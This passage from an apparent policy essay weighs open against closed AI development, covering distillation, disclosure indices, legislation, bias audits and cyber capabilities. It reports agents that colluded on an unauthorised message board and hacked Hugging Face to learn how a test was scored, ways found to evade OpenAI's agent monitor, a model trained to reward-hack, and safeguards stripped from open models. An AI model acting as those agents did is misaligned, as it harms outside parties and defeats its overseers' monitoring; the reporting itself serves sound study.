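All these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model goes on sale, because outsiders have no score for it before then. If a company has been using a model internally for three months before it launches, an open model that matches it 64 days after the launch is about five months behind the company. Raschka acknowledged that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag therefore shows how far the models people can download trail the ones they can buy, but Cascio was concerned with how far the public trails the most powerful AI in existence.

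The largest open models are available, but they need more computing power than most people own, so users commonly rent them from hosting companies. One such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Renters can still choose between hosts, which users of a closed model often cannot do. But Bostrom's expectation that open code would shift the advantage to the owners of computing power looks right so far.

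### Distillation

Closed models have also contributed to open ones through distillation, often against their owners' wishes. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, keeps the useful answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from Alibaba.

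That project is among the cases in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. American officials complained about the practice to Chinese regulators in July 2026 and publicly accused Chinese companies of it in September. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against any theft of intellectual property.

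Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much a leading model gains from it. Reuters also noted that a distilled model cannot reproduce all of its teacher's abilities, and that developers still need advanced computing power.

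The steady lag of a few months doesn't settle the question either. A student model can't be trained until its teacher exists, but a capable rival doing its own research might also be a few months behind. Borrowing also goes the other way. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

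### What developers disclose

Access to a finished model reveals little about the choices that went into it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build. The index, then in its third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects.

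The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven agreed, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. But there are other signs that companies were becoming less forthcoming. Of the companies contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024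 and only 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

Companies were most secretive about what Cascio most wanted to see. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources behind their models. Wan and colleagues suggested that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. IBM earned all 34 points, so disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

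The five open-weight developers scored higher on transparency, on average, than the eight closed ones, but open weights did not guarantee much transparency. DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26, while Writer, which offers its model only through its own service, came second overall.

Open releases still usually omit training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Some smaller projects do better. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a check of 39 models against 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. It gives the top score, 38 out of 42, to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose makers published its data and training code as well as its weights. The average score was about 27.

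Closed developers publish some things that many open-weight developers don't. Since 2024 OpenAI has published its Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave, and has put the text in the public domain. Anthropic publishes a similar document, which it calls a constitution. These documents state a developer's goals, which Cascio and Bostrom both wanted disclosed, but they leave out the rest of the training record. Without that record, outsiders can notice when a model breaks the Model Spec, but they cannot tell why it did or check that training followed the stated goals.

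Companies also alter their models after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine providers on how well they disclose such changes, and the average is 44% of the maximum. OpenAI came first with 62%, and Meta came last. But OpenAI ranked fifth among the six companies scored in all three editions of the Transparency Index, so how transparent a company appears depends a good deal on the questions asked. Voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies disclose information in private, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Private disclosure may help an inspector, but it doesn't enable the public scrutiny Cascio had in mind.

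### Asking the public

The two best-known attempts to let the public shape a model came from closed developers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, to help write principles for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's.

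The researchers turned the statements that had broad support into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. About half the content of the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as age and disability. This modestly supports Cascio's belief that a wider range of contributors can correct the makers' blind spots, though the contributors were all American and the researchers decided how to turn their statements into principles. As a result of the experiment, Anthropic added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024.

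OpenAI began in 2023 with its "democratic inputs" programme, which chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to design and test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind it. The programme led to a new team inside the company but did not change a model. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. It found that their rankings mostly agreed with what its Model Spec implied, and it revised some passages of the Spec where they didn't. The Model Spec guides training, so the effect of those revisions on any particular model is hard to isolate.

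In all of this work, the companies decided what to do with the answers, and nobody asked the participants whether the models should exist. Cascio had demanded, at minimum, a wider conversation. A few thousand people had one, but they could not make a company act on it.

### Congress and the unpublished framework

Governments can legally bind AI developers, and the public can influence governments through elections, lobbying and the courts. In the United States, these routes had produced no federal law on the most advanced models by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The same week, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory standards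 set by the government. They also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

Three more ambitious proposals were before Congress by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

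- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and hold developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

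The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the power of refusal that Hughes wanted in 2007 and Cascio left out. It was the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, which Hashim and colleagues considered a very long wait at the current pace of AI. All three bills would give the new powers to officials, so the public would take part by electing the people who appoint those officials.

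The executive branch already had its own voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release. The White House finalised it in the summer of 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it. Protect Democracy's Allen (2026) describes the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed very little.

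The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides then reached an agreement over the remaining documents, but the administration still declined to produce the important ones. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records, which include the seven-page framework, a draft executive order and 28 messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of official deliberations.

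Some of those grounds may justify withholding the customer lists. They are harder to accept for an entire seven-page document on how the government reviews AI on the public's behalf. Without it, voters cannot tell what officials ask of developers, which models they examine or which companies have agreed to take part.

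## Whether openness has made AI safer

The evidence supports Cascio on hidden bias and secrecy more than on misuse. Outsiders find more in a model when they have its weights and training data, and secrecy has hidden serious problems from the public. But cybersecurity defenders made some of their largest gains while attackers lacked the same tools.

### Looking for hidden bias

A programmer can read a line of source code and work out what it does, but a model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, so outsiders learn about an open-weight model mostly by experiment. They run it many times, change the prompt or the weights, and see how its answers change.

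In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a bias in DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers had found it by running the downloaded model themselves, so that no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. When they asked for programs without mentioning anything political, 19% of the code was vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2% when they said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even after planning the code in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek had probably not intended the insecure code. It suggested that the cause was training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but could not confirm this without DeepSeek's training data. Such a side effect would be close to the unconscious bias that Cascio described.

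Rager and colleagues searched more systematically in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). They wrote the first words of a model's reply so that it would continue by listing subjects it avoids, then checked whether it refused to discuss them. They first tried the method on Tulu 3, whose makers had published its safety training data, so the researchers knew which topics the search should find. With 1,000 prompts, it found 31 of 36. They also tested a version of R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The full model answered freely, but a copy compressed to save memory still gave some of the old refusals.

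Outsiders can test closed models too, and Rager and colleagues ran their search on one of Anthropic's. But an experiment at Anthropic suggests that customers' access is often not enough. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in training, even when doing so made its answers worse. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it supports Cascio's case for openness. But the training data greatly helped the successful teams, and most open-weight releases leave it out.

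Even people who have all the files cannot fully explain a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If full-time specialists with access to all the files cannot fully explain a model, millions of volunteers will not be able to either.

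Lindsey also gave a reason why access to the weights may become more important. Developers catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Inspectors then need to examine the network's internal activity, which outsiders can do only if they have the weights or the developer gives them access.

### Cascio's two precedents

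Cascio cited SARS and digital security as cases where open access had made a danger more manageable. SARS supports his argument against secrecy, because the Chinese authorities concealed the outbreak during the winter of 2002–03 and the disease spread abroad. In March 2003 the World Health Organization linked 11 laboratories in nine countries, which identified the virus within about a month. But the laboratories exchanged their unpublished results over a secure website and in daily conference calls. Health workers then stopped the disease mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The case is good evidence for rapid sharing among experts but weaker evidence for giving dangerous knowledge to everyone.

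Openness has a mixed record on software security, because people often don't read open code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* describes a flaw in the open-source browser Firefox that went unfixed for two decades.

AI now does some of the code review that open-source projects lack people to do. In two weeks, researchers at Anthropic and Mozilla used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

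Closed code is losing its protection for the same reason. Anthropic also tested whether a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work backwards from a security fix to an attack on computers that had not yet installed it. The model built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The targets differ too much for a strict comparison, but attackers no longer need the source code or a rare expert to build such attacks.

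### What a lag gives defenders

In October 2026 Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on their index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the closed models just below and above it as GPT-5.4 (March), at 157, and GPT-5.5 (April), at 162. Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some scores are based on only a few tests.

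The lag was shorter, roughly five months, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, about seven weeks before Lee and Barry published. During those five months, closed developers could largely decide who used a model of that ability. Defenders with access could look for flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, attackers could search for whatever flaws remained, including old ones on machines that nobody had updated.

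Defenders still had an advantage after that, because they could use closed models that scored 171, while attackers using downloaded models were limited to 160. If the lag fell to zero, defenders would lose both their head start and their better models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

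Anthropic deliberately used the lag by withholding Mythos Preview from the public in April and giving it to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic has an interest in the programme's reputation, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. Mozilla's figures are better evidence because they count repairs. After getting access to the model, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

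Z.ai objected to this arrangement. As Baptista and Chen reported, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not control them. The objection is fair, since early access for chosen defenders does little for everyone else. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai evidently thought early access was useful, though it disagreed with Anthropic about how long to wait and whom to include.

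An experiment at Epoch AI shows how openness can help an attacker. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the new code before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 these fixes and up to 48 hours to attack the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer.

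The researchers spent more than $100,000 preparing and running the Firefox attacks, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it, so an open model helped the defence here too. They drew no conclusion about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, but they advised developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them. That advice conflicts with Cascio's belief in open access, though it would keep the fixes private for only days.

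The best defence of open models is Lambert's (2026) *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He argued that people had described Mythos Preview as something close to a weapon of mass disruption, and that GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability without causing a catastrophe. He accepted that attacks would increase but expected them to speed up existing trouble rather than cause a new kind of disaster. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack, since a hacker using the Firefox attack must still get victims to visit the page. Lambert first made the main argument a few weeks earlier, before a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". At the end of October he largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous.

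Lambert had also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, though he later doubted that "fine" was the right word. The calm he saw in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release only weakly supports this, because by then defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos Preview's help. A leak in April would have given attackers the same model before most of those repairs.

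### Making open release safer

A company that runs a model as a service can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this with weights that people have downloaded.

The usual safeguards fail for a related reason. Some are separate programs that check requests and answers, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave them out. Others train the model to refuse, but this leaves most of its dangerous knowledge in place, so further training can undo the refusals. Simpler techniques are often enough. Fasano and colleagues used them to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques did not work against the protected versions of Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused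 none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks, although it might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

A more promising method is to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material useful for biological weapons out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The models lost little or no ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.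 The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection against a person who already has the right documents or connects the model to a search engine. The models were also far smaller than the leading open ones.

Moonshot has tried filtering on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology because it depends heavily on general programming skill, which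 Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering therefore looks most useful when the danger comes from specialised facts that ordinary users rarely need.

Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become before they release it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks that could cause harm. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. Such a test can justify a release, but somebody may later find a better way to retrain the model.

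### Secrecy and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

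This supports Cascio's claim that secrecy makes it harder to respond to danger. Hugging Face could not prepare for an experiment it could not see, and the public needed an investigator with inside information to learn what had happened. Outsiders needed prompt access to OpenAI's records of the incident. Open weights would not have helped, because the message board existed only in the records of that test, and they might have made things worse by letting anyone run the same agents with even weaker containment.

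METR's work shows that an outside audit can find safety problems without making everything public. In the autumn, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

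METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it had seen examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that version would have thought.

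The limits of this arrangement became clear in November. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This may be a good reason, and it is close to Bostrom's argument that openness can intensify a race. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word for one of the most important facts about AI.

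An auditor like METR also needs the developer's consent. The developer decides what the auditor may examine and how much it may publish, and can refuse access next time. An auditor that wants to be invited back may hesitate to be harsh. Open weights remove part of this problem. Anthropic, CAISI and Epoch AI could all test Z.ai's open-weight models without its permission. For closed models, inspectors would have the same independence only if they had a legal right of access, such as the one the proposed SAFE AI Act would create.

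### The weaknesses in cryptography

A dispute in December 2026 tested Cascio's ideas in a field with a long tradition of openness. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, because they trust a method after many skilled people have tried and failed to break it. In 2022, for example, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a new US encryption standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE was still under public review, so governments and companies had not yet adopted it as a standard.

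On 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI three days later. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. The companies had reported the flaws to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

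The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their statement did not announce a pause, and it cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner who had just argued against slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, favoured careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume that discoveries would stay in one country or a few laboratories. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing.

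Goldwasser's argument is strong because a pause would stop only the people who agree to it. The flaws count against the many-eyes argument, since experts had been free to study the mathematics and had apparently missed them. But they are also a reason to keep looking, now that AI can find flaws that people missed.

The companies' secrecy about their methods is easier to defend than a pause would be. Nobody can quickly replace encryption across the internet, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing an attack now would help attackers immediately, and defenders already know the remedy and can start without the details.

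Secrecy still has drawbacks. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies did not name the affected algorithms. It also reports that the three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone called the threat significant. Outsiders cannot tell which assessment is closer to the truth, or which of their systems to replace first. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for publishing theirs.
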